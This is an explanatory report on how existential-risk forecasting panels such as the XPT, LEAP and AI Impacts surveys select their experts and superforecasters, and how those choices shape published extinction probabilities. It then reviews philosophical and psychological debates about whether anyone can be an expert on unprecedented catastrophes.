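# Who counts as an expert on existential risk, and how the choice of forecasters shapes the estimates

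## How do forecasting panels decide whom to call an expert?

Existential-risk forecasting assigns probabilities to human extinction and other disasters from which humanity would never recover. Most of the published figures come from panels. A research team chooses some people, asks each of them how likely the disaster is by a certain date, and reports the median answer. Such polls date back to at least 1973. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) recounts one that the AI researcher Donald Michie described that year. Michie had polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States who worked in machine intelligence or a nearby field, but he did not explain how he decided which fields were near enough. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought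 it substantial.

Later organisers have had to define experts more precisely, and their choices affect the results. The claim that experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. That figure is the median answer of the tournament's AI experts, a group of at most 32 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the nuclear and biological experts on the same panel gave 2% and the general existential risk specialists gave 4.75%. The organisers counted all of these people as experts, so anyone who writes that "experts say 3%" is relying on how the organisers sorted applicants.

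### Terms and thresholds

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Research teams define it differently, so a probability means little unless the definition is given. The XPT's organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would fit the AI Impacts wording but not count as extinction in the XPT.

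Half the panel's answers fall above the median and half below, so extreme answers hardly move it, though they can change the mean a lot. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines able to do most human jobs existed. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000.

A sampling frame is the list of people a team could have invited. It lets the team compare those who answered with those who did not. A team without one can describe its panel but cannot tell who is missing from it.

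Many panels include superforecasters alongside experts. Superforecasters are generalists who were accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The company that runs the site keeps the list of superforecasters.

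Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members prioritize reducing existential risk, and these panels include many of them.

### Applications and judges

The organisers of the XPT let people apply. They wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, academic departments, and research labs in universities and companies, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. An early sign-up page, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a plan for "teaming up subject-matter experts with superforecasters" but set no criteria for who counted as an expert. In a fuller call later, the organisers asked for people who had studied existential-risk topics "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for twelve to sixteen weeks. They encouraged people who were unsure whether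 they qualified to apply anyway, and offered pay of $2,000 to $10,000.

Hundreds of people came forward. Two analysts, working independently, went through the applicants' publication records and work histories, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. The same analysts sorted the successful applicants by field. Where they disagreed, a third rater settled the matter after a group discussion. The outcome was a panel of 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. Alongside them sat 89 superforecasters. (The institute's own series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, has the two totals the wrong way round, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and the slip is easy to copy.)

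An expert's field determined whether they counted as a domain expert on a given question. On questions about nuclear war, the 12 nuclear specialists were domain experts and a machine-learning researcher was a non-domain expert. On questions about AI, these roles were reversed. The organisers published each group's answers separately, so one person's forecasts could count towards the domain experts' median on one question and the non-domain experts' median on another. The general experts do not belong to a single field, and the tables usually list them separately.

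An advantage of this procedure is that human judges can recognise experts whom a citation count would miss. Existential risk has few degree courses and journals, and some of the people who have thought hardest about it have unusual careers. But the judges looked for the applicants with the most expertise, so the standard depended on who else had applied. The published description sets no minimum number of papers or years of work, and it covers both well-published AI researchers at leading labs and graduate students with a background in synthetic biology.

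The people labeled experts had not necessarily done much recent work on the subject, either. In a survey of the panel, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours (five weeks of full-time work) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

Secondhand accounts of the results could easily give readers the wrong idea of who was on the panel. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives climatologists and nuclear policy experts as examples of the domain experts, but those two fields supplied 21 of the 80. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*,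 Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) instead call the two groups specialists and generalists. These are more modest terms, since a specialist in a subject need not have any authority about the year 2100. The organisers also warned in an appendix to the full report that the people who signed up could not be treated as representative of the experts in each field. Because they had advertised openly and had no sampling frame, they could not measure how much the panel differed from those experts.

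### Publication lists

A team that wants a rule anyone can check usually selects experts by their publications. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). The team collected about 21,800 names, found addresses for 20,066 of them, and received 2,778 responses. Its 2022 survey was narrower and went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021.

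Tripling the number of recipients and venues might have changed the kind of person who responded to the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues checked and found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. The exact choice of venues within machine-learning research therefore seems not to matter much. The comparison doesn't show whether inviting people from outside machine-learning research would have changed the results.

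To count as an expert in the survey by Grace and colleagues, a researcher needed only one paper in the previous year, on any topic the venue accepted. A doctoral student with a first publication on image segmentation counted as much as a professor with a laboratory. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the survey did not fill up with people for whom the future of AI is an ideological cause. That seems right, but the figure also suggests that about nine in ten respondents were answering outside the subject they know best.

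Choosing experts by citation count produces a quite different set of researchers. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, one of which was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft's academic search engine. Counting citations over all years favours long careers, and Müller and Bostrom note that this group was senior, older than the average academic, and heavily American. For another group, they wrote to the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.

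The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, makes the most elaborate use of publications to choose experts. Its first three rounds covered AI progress, AI in science, and AI adoption, so the panel is more about the future of AI than about extinction. Murphy and colleagues set out to recruit "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult", and divided them into four frames: computer science, economics, industry and policy.

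For computer science, they used a database of scholarly papers to find the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and added the 100 most-cited of those who had first published within the past twelve years, with each paper's citations adjusted for its age. They then found the NeurIPS and ICLR papers that reviewers had rated highest, weighting each score by the reviewer's stated confidence, and invited the first authors. This brought in younger researchers whose work had not had time to collect citations. A later round added leading professors from ten highly ranked departments.

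Any search for top AI authors needs a definition of the field, and the one used here is broad. It includes papers on topics such as reinforcement learning and adversarial robustness, but also machine learning for earthquake warning, solar-radiation forecasts and mineral prospecting. An author could in principle make the list through work that has almost nothing to do with the AI systems that worry people. The definition doesn't exclude such authors, but limiting the list to the top 200 probably removes most of them.

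The team found economists through a similar search for highly cited papers on AI, technology and growth, and required at least 400 citations or a post at one of the top fifty institutions. It added the members of a standing panel of prominent US economists and, later, speakers and attendees at conferences on the economics of AI. At one point it meant to invite the top fifty names on a list but invited fifty-seven through a clerical error. The error matters little, since the cutoff of fifty was itself largely arbitrary.

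### Employers, conferences and recommendations

Much of the knowledge about advanced AI is held by company employees, many of whom publish little. Murphy and colleagues therefore built their industry sampling frame partly by seeking out company employees. They invited people listed as core contributors to the models with the most training compute or the best results on a public leaderboard. They also took the thirty AI companies that had raised the most money, all with at least $500 million, including Waymo and Databricks, and randomly selected engineering and research staff from a commercial database of company contacts. The database had no contact details for ten of the thirty companies, so this part of the frame excluded their employees.

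For policy, the team listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks, and chose up to five research staff at random from each. It also invited the people *TIME* magazine had named among the hundred most influential in AI in 2023 and 2024. It let invitees recommend others, asking each to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against people recommending only those who share their views. Recommended people had to meet the requirements of one of the other categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (more than 300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). Recommendations led to 172 further invitations, and the thresholds excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

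By the end of the first three rounds, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The team grouped them by current employer, regardless of how it had found them. A computer scientist found through a famous paper counts as industry if they now work at an AI company. As a result, the industry group is more academic than readers might expect. Its median member has 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists, although citation data exist for only 59% of the industry group.

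Panels must also decide how to weight the experts they admit. LEAP's combined expert figures give each of its four categories a quarter of the weight, although 36% of the people invited were from industry and 16% from policy. Economists therefore account for a quarter of a combined "expert" result, which is reasonable for questions about AI and work but more debatable for questions about what AI systems will be able to do.

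Müller and Bostrom invited the participants of a 2011 meeting in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. They also invited the participants of two 2012 meetings in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth, which they had organised or hosted. They knew that the Thessaloniki participants were mostly theorists and often sceptical of large claims, while the Oxford participants mostly did technical work and were committed to general AI as a goal. Inviting opposed schools is a fair way to show the range of opinion, but pooling their answers is awkward. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from the Oxford meetings. That group's median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. The pooled median, which the abstract gives as the start of a range, was also 2040.

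Respondents also rated their own expertise, which few teams ask them to do. On a scale from 0 (no expertise) to 9 (expert), they averaged 5.85 for the questions in the survey and 6.26 for technical work in AI. Of the respondents, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers, and one gave no academic discipline. The survey's subtitle describes all their answers as "expert opinion".

### What the rules measure

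The admission rules draw on five kinds of evidence, in very different proportions.

| Panel | Publications | Employment | Reputation | Time spent on the risk | Past forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts | Weighed by analysts | Weighed by analysts | No separate test | Mentioned in the call, no minimum | Not a stated criterion |
| LEAP experts | Citations or reviewers' scores | Staff of chosen companies and think tanks | *TIME* list, recommendations | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
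| AI Impacts, 2023 | One paper at six venues | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Müller and Bostrom | Citations, or membership of a body of published researchers | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | At most, attendance at a relevant conference | Not a criterion |
| Superforecasters in the XPT and LEAP | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | The whole criterion |

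As the last column shows, no team chose its experts for having forecast well, while the superforecasters needed no other qualification. A practical reason is that there are no track records on extinction to consult. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as one "with slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Records on shorter-term questions are possible, and the LEAP team is building them by scoring its panellists' forecasts as they come due. It plans to examine whether the accurate panellists see the long run differently, but it gets this information only after choosing its experts.

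Time spent studying the risk is almost as rare a criterion in the table, though it seems the most direct qualification. One reason is that it is hard to verify. An organiser can look up a paper or a job title, but has to take an applicant's word for a year of reading. The other reason is that people seldom give hundreds of hours to a danger they consider imaginary, so selecting for hours would also tend to select for people who are worried about the risk.

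A forecaster's employment indicates access to information that companies have not released, which publications miss. Several LEAP panellists skip particular questions because they have inside information. The panel is right to allow this, since panellists earn prizes for accuracy, but it keeps some of the knowledge the team recruited them for out of the median forecast.

Reputation is the hardest of the five to defend as a measure of knowledge. It makes more sense given LEAP's stated aim, which is to record the views of the people policymakers would consult. Such a panel can show a minister what her advisers are likely to tell her, but she needs a reason beyond their prominence to trust that they are right.

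*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys and says that LEAP addresses some of these weaknesses by questioning one panel repeatedly. Repeated questioning shows how each expert's views change, but it does not correct any bias in how the panel was chosen.

### One software engineer, four panels

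To see the differences, suppose an applicant is a software engineer who has worked at an AI company for two years, published nothing, and spent 300 hours reading about AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

She could have applied to the XPT, since the call welcomed informal study and she had done 300 hours of reading. But the analysts rated applicants on their publications and work history, and she has no publications and only two years of work. It is unclear from the published rule whether private reading counted. Her chances would also have depended on who else applied. If the organisers had accepted her, they would probably have classed her as an AI expert because of her employer, and her answer would have contributed to that group's 3%. An analyst who gave more weight to her reading might have placed her with the general experts, whose median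 was 4.75%, and the published description allows either label.

Under LEAP, whether the engineer counts as an expert depends almost entirely on her employer and not at all on her reading. She doesn't qualify for the computer-science or economics frames, and she would qualify for the policy frame only if she moved to a think tank. If she works for one of the thirty best-funded AI companies, the contact database covers that company, and the random draw selects her, she is invited as an industry expert. At a frontier lab, she would normally need to be a credited contributor to a model. At a small start-up, she couldn't qualify through the company lists, even if she did the same job with the same skill. A colleague could recommend her, but because she has no citations, she would still have to satisfy one of the other categories. The published rule leaves unclear whether an engineer at a well-funded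 company does so without being selected in the random draw.

AI Impacts invited only people who had published at one of six venues. Someone who had helped with a single conference paper at one of them in 2022 was eligible, even if they had spent no time thinking about extinction.

She could not have entered Müller and Bostrom's survey as one of the hundred most-cited authors, or through the Greek association, which takes only published researchers. But if she had registered for the Oxford meetings in December 2012, she would have been on the list of participants, and her answers would have counted as much as anyone else's there. The XPT and LEAP would have called her a superforecaster only if she had earned that status in forecasting competitions, regardless of her job or what she had read.

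The same person, with the same knowledge, can therefore be an AI expert, a general expert, an industry expert or no expert, depending on which team classifies her. The teams that would leave her out have some justification, because they can defend every name on their lists to a sceptic and nobody can check her 300 hours of reading. But if she did that reading within a year and it counts as work on the risk, she had put in more time than most of the XPT's experts reported. These teams would be excluding her because her knowledge is hard to verify, without evidence that she knows less.

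### Disputed labels in the XPT

The engineer is invented, but at least one person much like her may have sat on the panel. After the results appeared, several people who said they had taken part discussed their labels in online comments, mostly anonymously. Their accounts are unconfirmed. One commenter, who had worked with machine-learning systems for many years, claimed expertise in software engineering but not in forecasting. This person supposed that the organisers had classified them as an expert, and could not see why anyone would consider them a specialist in long-run risks to humanity.

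Another commenter wrote that, as far as they understood, the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, which they were not. If true, this would be a more serious fault, because the superforecaster label is supposed to rest on a measured record. But both commenters were guessing at their own classification. The institute took its superforecasters for LEAP from Good Judgment's list and its own contacts. If it recruited the same way in 2022, an outsider who answered an advertisement is more likely to have been counted as an expert, and the problem would then lie in the expert group instead. A third commenter, who said they had no relevant qualifications, described being accepted, completing the first round and then withdrawing, and did not know whether the organisers had kept their answers.

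Other comments suggest that the labels could be accurate and still mislead. One participant reported having a doctorate in machine learning but being grouped with the superforecasters. On paper, this person was better qualified on AI than some of the people the organisers called experts, yet their forecasts were counted with the generalists'. A participant who had joined as a biology expert recalled having little to contribute on the AI questions and going along with everyone else's predictions. If so, the median for non-domain experts on AI includes at least one forecast taken from the rest of the panel.

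## Can anyone be an expert on an event that has never happened?

The labels on these panels imply that some people know more than others about how likely extinction is. Whether anyone does depends partly on what expertise is, which philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have defined differently.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions correctly. When almost everyone is badly wrong about a subject, being slightly less wrong doesn't make someone an expert. A reputation for expertise isn't enough either, since people make mistakes about who deserves one.

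Goldman separates a field's main questions from questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. A person who knows only the evidence and the opinions is an expert in what he calls a weak sense. Existential risk has experts of this kind. Someone can know every published argument about an AI takeover, and who has answered whom, and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about its probability. An expert in Goldman's strong sense would have to be roughly right about that probability, and at present nobody can identify such experts.

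### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman is mainly concerned with a layperson who has to choose between rival experts, and readers of the XPT are in that position. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

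Outsiders usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman suggests that they can still pick up indirect signs, such as one expert answering every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. The XPT's organisers had participants debate for months and paid prizes for useful comments, which should have brought out such signs. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers, who read the exchanges as they happened. Karger thought some were excellent, but others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He called the persuasion "largely a wash". The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so a large gap remained.

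Counting heads is a natural fallback, and Goldman shows when it fails. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, a listener should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

Y's contribution is the second fraction. If Y would follow X as readily when X is wrong as when X is right, that fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If ten experts are each twice as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, their agreement on H multiplies its odds by 1,024 if they reach their views independently, but only by 2 if nine of them copy the tenth.

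Some copying occurred in the XPT. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord lists his personal estimates of various risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Goldman would agree at least that if several experts start from Ord's estimates and adjust them little, a reader should count their forecasts as roughly one.

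Credentials also depend on agreement. Goldman points out that established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate in virology therefore has the backing of a field with a long record of results. No established method exists for estimating the chance of extinction, so no authority can certify that a student has mastered one.

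To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Experts on AI extinction have conflicting interests. Staff at AI companies gain from continued development, while researchers with grants to reduce the risk gain if funders take it seriously. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can't find it by comparing one member with another.

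He thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Today only someone with astronomical training can say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but on the day anybody there can look up and check. People who repeatedly get such predictions right must know something the rest of us don't. Laypeople can't test extinction forecasters this way. If humanity dies out by 2100, nobody will be left to check. The AI experts' forecast implies a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

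A layperson could judge the question directly instead of choosing between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach "extremely unpromising" because the paper assumes that training gives experts a significant edge. For the overall probability of extinction, that assumption is in dispute.

### Practice without feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied how firefighters and nurses get theirs right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

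Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein describe its environment as "zero-validity", citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have said how.

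Extinction forecasting looks worse still. The event can't happen repeatedly, and the only feedback anyone receives is that it hasn't happened yet. Fifty years of survival would be 95% likely if the annual risk were one in a thousand and almost certain if it were one in a million, so even a lifetime of watching teaches a forecaster very little about which is right. Colleagues respond quickly to a forecast, but their responses mainly show the forecaster what they believe. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise should lead to superior performance that a person can reproduce, but they note that some researchers leave out this requirement and rely on peer nominations. Panel organisers also have to choose experts largely without evidence of such performance.

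Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas an extinction forecaster can reason slowly and use models. They accept that simple statistical formulas often beat human judges when cues are weak, because a formula applies those cues consistently. But building such a formula requires a body of similar cases and a measurable outcome, and forecasters of human extinction have neither.

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier reviewed why some studies of experts found impressive skill and others found very little, and *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traced the difference to the tasks. Researchers saw competence in physicists and other experts in static domains, but mostly not in clinical psychologists and other experts on behaviour. As Kahneman and Klein summarise his review, astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, court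 judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good, and the material stayed the same while they examined it.

Extinction risks differ widely by these standards. An astronomer estimating asteroid impacts is doing one of Shanteau's good tasks. Estimating the chance of nuclear war is much like an intelligence analyst's work. AI risk combines questions about machines, which researchers can test, with questions about how companies and governments will behave decades from now.

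Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and a weather forecaster may predict temperature well but hail badly. Professionals find it hard to tell where their skill stops, because they can feel as certain when they lack skill as when they have it. A forecaster's confidence about extinction is therefore poor evidence that they know anything about it.

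### Doing the work and discussing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish experts by what they can do. Contributory experts can do the work of a field, while interactional experts can't do it but have learned to discuss it competently by spending a long time with people who can. Collins himself became an interactional expert by spending many years with physicists who search for gravitational waves.

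Nobody has contributory expertise in human extinction as a whole. People have it in parts of the subject, such as growing viruses, training AI systems, planning nuclear forces or modelling the climate. The general experts on the XPT come closer to having interactional expertise. A philosopher who has spent ten years talking with virologists and machine-learning researchers may be better placed to consider the whole question than someone who has spent those years in one laboratory, because a path to extinction usually involves several fields.

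However, practitioners keep interactional experts accurate by catching their mistakes, as virologists do for people who talk about virology. There are no practitioners for the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, so a fluent speaker can be badly wrong about it without anyone noticing.

### Knowing how it could happen and knowing how likely it is

A risk estimate draws on knowing how the disaster could happen and how to turn that knowledge into a probability. People can have either without the other. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000. She reasoned that dangerous allergies to stings are probably more common than fatal lightning strikes, and raised her estimate to one in 70,000. The answer is about one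 in 50,000. Karger had told her nothing about bees or allergies. She had lacked a sense of how likely rare causes of death are, and one comparison greatly improved her estimate.

The same weakness can have far larger effects on extinction forecasts. Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%. The team then showed them eight to ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000, although they had learned nothing new about AI. The lower number isn't necessarily better, because when the team later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the smallest one left. At the time of the interview, the team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, so its effect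 on their forecasts was unknown.

Knowing how a catastrophe would happen isn't enough to estimate its probability. A virologist might understand exactly how a certain engineered virus would kill. To estimate the chance that it ends humanity, she also needs the chances that someone makes it, that it gets out, that public-health measures fail, and that it reaches every isolated population. If she gives each of these four steps a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the result is one in 10,000. If she gives each step 30%, the result is about one in 120, which is 81 times higher. For most of the steps, her laboratory training gives her little reason to prefer either figure.

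Superforecasters have the opposite problem. A forecaster with excellent calibration, whose 10% forecasts come true about a tenth of the time, still has to learn from a virologist whether such a virus could exist. Without that knowledge, the forecaster may be carefully assigning probabilities to the wrong possibilities.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has the knowledge required, at least for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to how often similar events have happened, derive the figure from a trustworthy model, or offer her track record as a reason to trust her judgment. They hold that all three fail for extinction from AI, and that the published figures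 are guesses that look more scientific than they are.

They object to using these figures in public policy, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision-makers. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a number from a forecaster's intuition isn't one.

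People can make a defensible estimate of the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, though no human being has ever witnessed one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Someone can therefore be an expert on an event that has never happened, provided that smaller events of the same kind follow a known pattern.

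Narayanan and Kapoor see no such pattern for AI. Forecasters have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. Past cases could therefore inform parts of the estimate, such as how quickly governments regulate a dangerous technology, but they don't help much with the chance of losing control, on which the total largely depends.

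They also stress that the forecasts vary widely. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%. With a spread that wide, many of the forecasters must be far from the truth, but not necessarily all of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating rare events, which is too strong. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability of an event, and so does G, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score. Both scores are standard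 rules for grading probabilities against outcomes.

These numbers are huge because F and G answer different sets of questions, so luck affects the gap between their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 out of 100 and cancel out. The average gap in logarithmic score is then about ε²/4 per question, where ε is G's floor of 1%. The variance of the gap is also about ε²/4, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use a variance of about 0.1. The number of questions required falls to roughly 11/ε², or 110,000, and only about 1,100 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%. The Brier score needs slightly fewer. An examiner who asked only about rare events could therefore tell G from F with about a thousand questions, which would be laborious but possible.

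Karger has begun testing people on rare events whose frequencies are known. The results can show who handles small probabilities well, but not that the skill carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case on this point. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, her record would give people little reason to believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because scoring rules can penalize underestimates of rare events much more severely than overestimates, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. This matters less for the XPT than they suggest, because the tournament's report focuses on long-run forecasts that earned no reward for accuracy, as Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI research attracts people who already believe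 that AI can change the world, and that people who already think AI is likely to end in disaster are more inclined to take up forecasting. This self-selection is a more serious problem than the scoring rules. They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

Much of the disagreement is about that last step, and it is more political than statistical. Someone who thinks AI companies are exposing the public to danger without its consent will want the companies to bear the burden of proof. On that view, unreliable probabilities weaken the case for allowing development as much as the case for restricting it.

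### The case for stating a number anyway

Karger defends forecasting in general by arguing that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but the participants rarely say how large they think it is. Once someone writes the numbers down, others can say that they are much more or much less worried, and they can discuss why they disagree. Karger adds that the experts and the superforecasters could both be wrong, and that the truth need not lie between their estimates.

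Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay illustrates his point. They advise governments against restricting AI development partly because they think such policies are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is also a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and leaving out a number doesn't make it more reliable. They also recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risk levels, which requires some view of how wide that range is.

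Describing a risk in words can mislead people as much as giving a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%. Karger takes this as evidence that very intelligent people can be badly calibrated about unlikely events, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite it to show that the numbers mean different things to different people. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, most listeners would have badly misunderstood her view.

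Karger compares the forecasts to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because economists can regularly check inflation forecasts against actual figures. His more useful suggestion is that analysts run a calculation with both 0.3% and 3%. If the recommended policy is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, the policy depends on a number nobody knows well. This avoids having to decide which group is expert, though it assumes that their figures cover the plausible range.

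The two sides agree on more than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests, since both want forecasters to explain their reasoning. Karger acknowledges that officials find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers and easier to act on an account of the important mechanisms. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its forecasters' reasons, and think a survey that reports only totals should carry no weight. Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed the methods used to quantify existential risks and found no single best one, but some versions were much better than others, and people in the field often kept citing the poor ones.

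### Who decides what the risk is?

So far, this report has treated the risk itself as settled and only its probability as unknown. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who were researchers in the field at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, question that. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm.

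In a 2024 book version, Cremer and Kemp describe the field as heavily influenced by a "techno-utopian approach". Under this approach, an existential risk is a threat to a very large amount of future value, which is not the same as human extinction. How much value is at stake depends on the assumptions that actions should be judged by the total welfare they produce (utilitarianism), that technology should take people beyond their present limits (transhumanism), and that the far future deserves great weight (longtermism). Cremer and Kemp say that most people don't hold these views, and they object to a field that speaks for humanity adopting a minority's outlook. They add that this outlook suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risk.

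If they are right, the problem starts before anyone chooses a panel. Suppose humanity survives for a million years in modest comfort but never expands into space. This might count as a disaster if catastrophe is measured by lost potential, but not if it is measured by deaths. A field that defines its subject by lost potential will tend to recognise people who find that standard natural as experts. The XPT's organisers found experts partly through their professional networks, and Karger accepts as fair the criticism that some of those experts had ties to effective altruism.

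Defenders of the panels can fairly reply that the XPT's definition requires no view about utilitarianism or the far future, because the question was whether the population would fall below 5,000. This reply works less well for AI Impacts, which asked about "severe disempowerment" and left respondents to decide what counts as severe.

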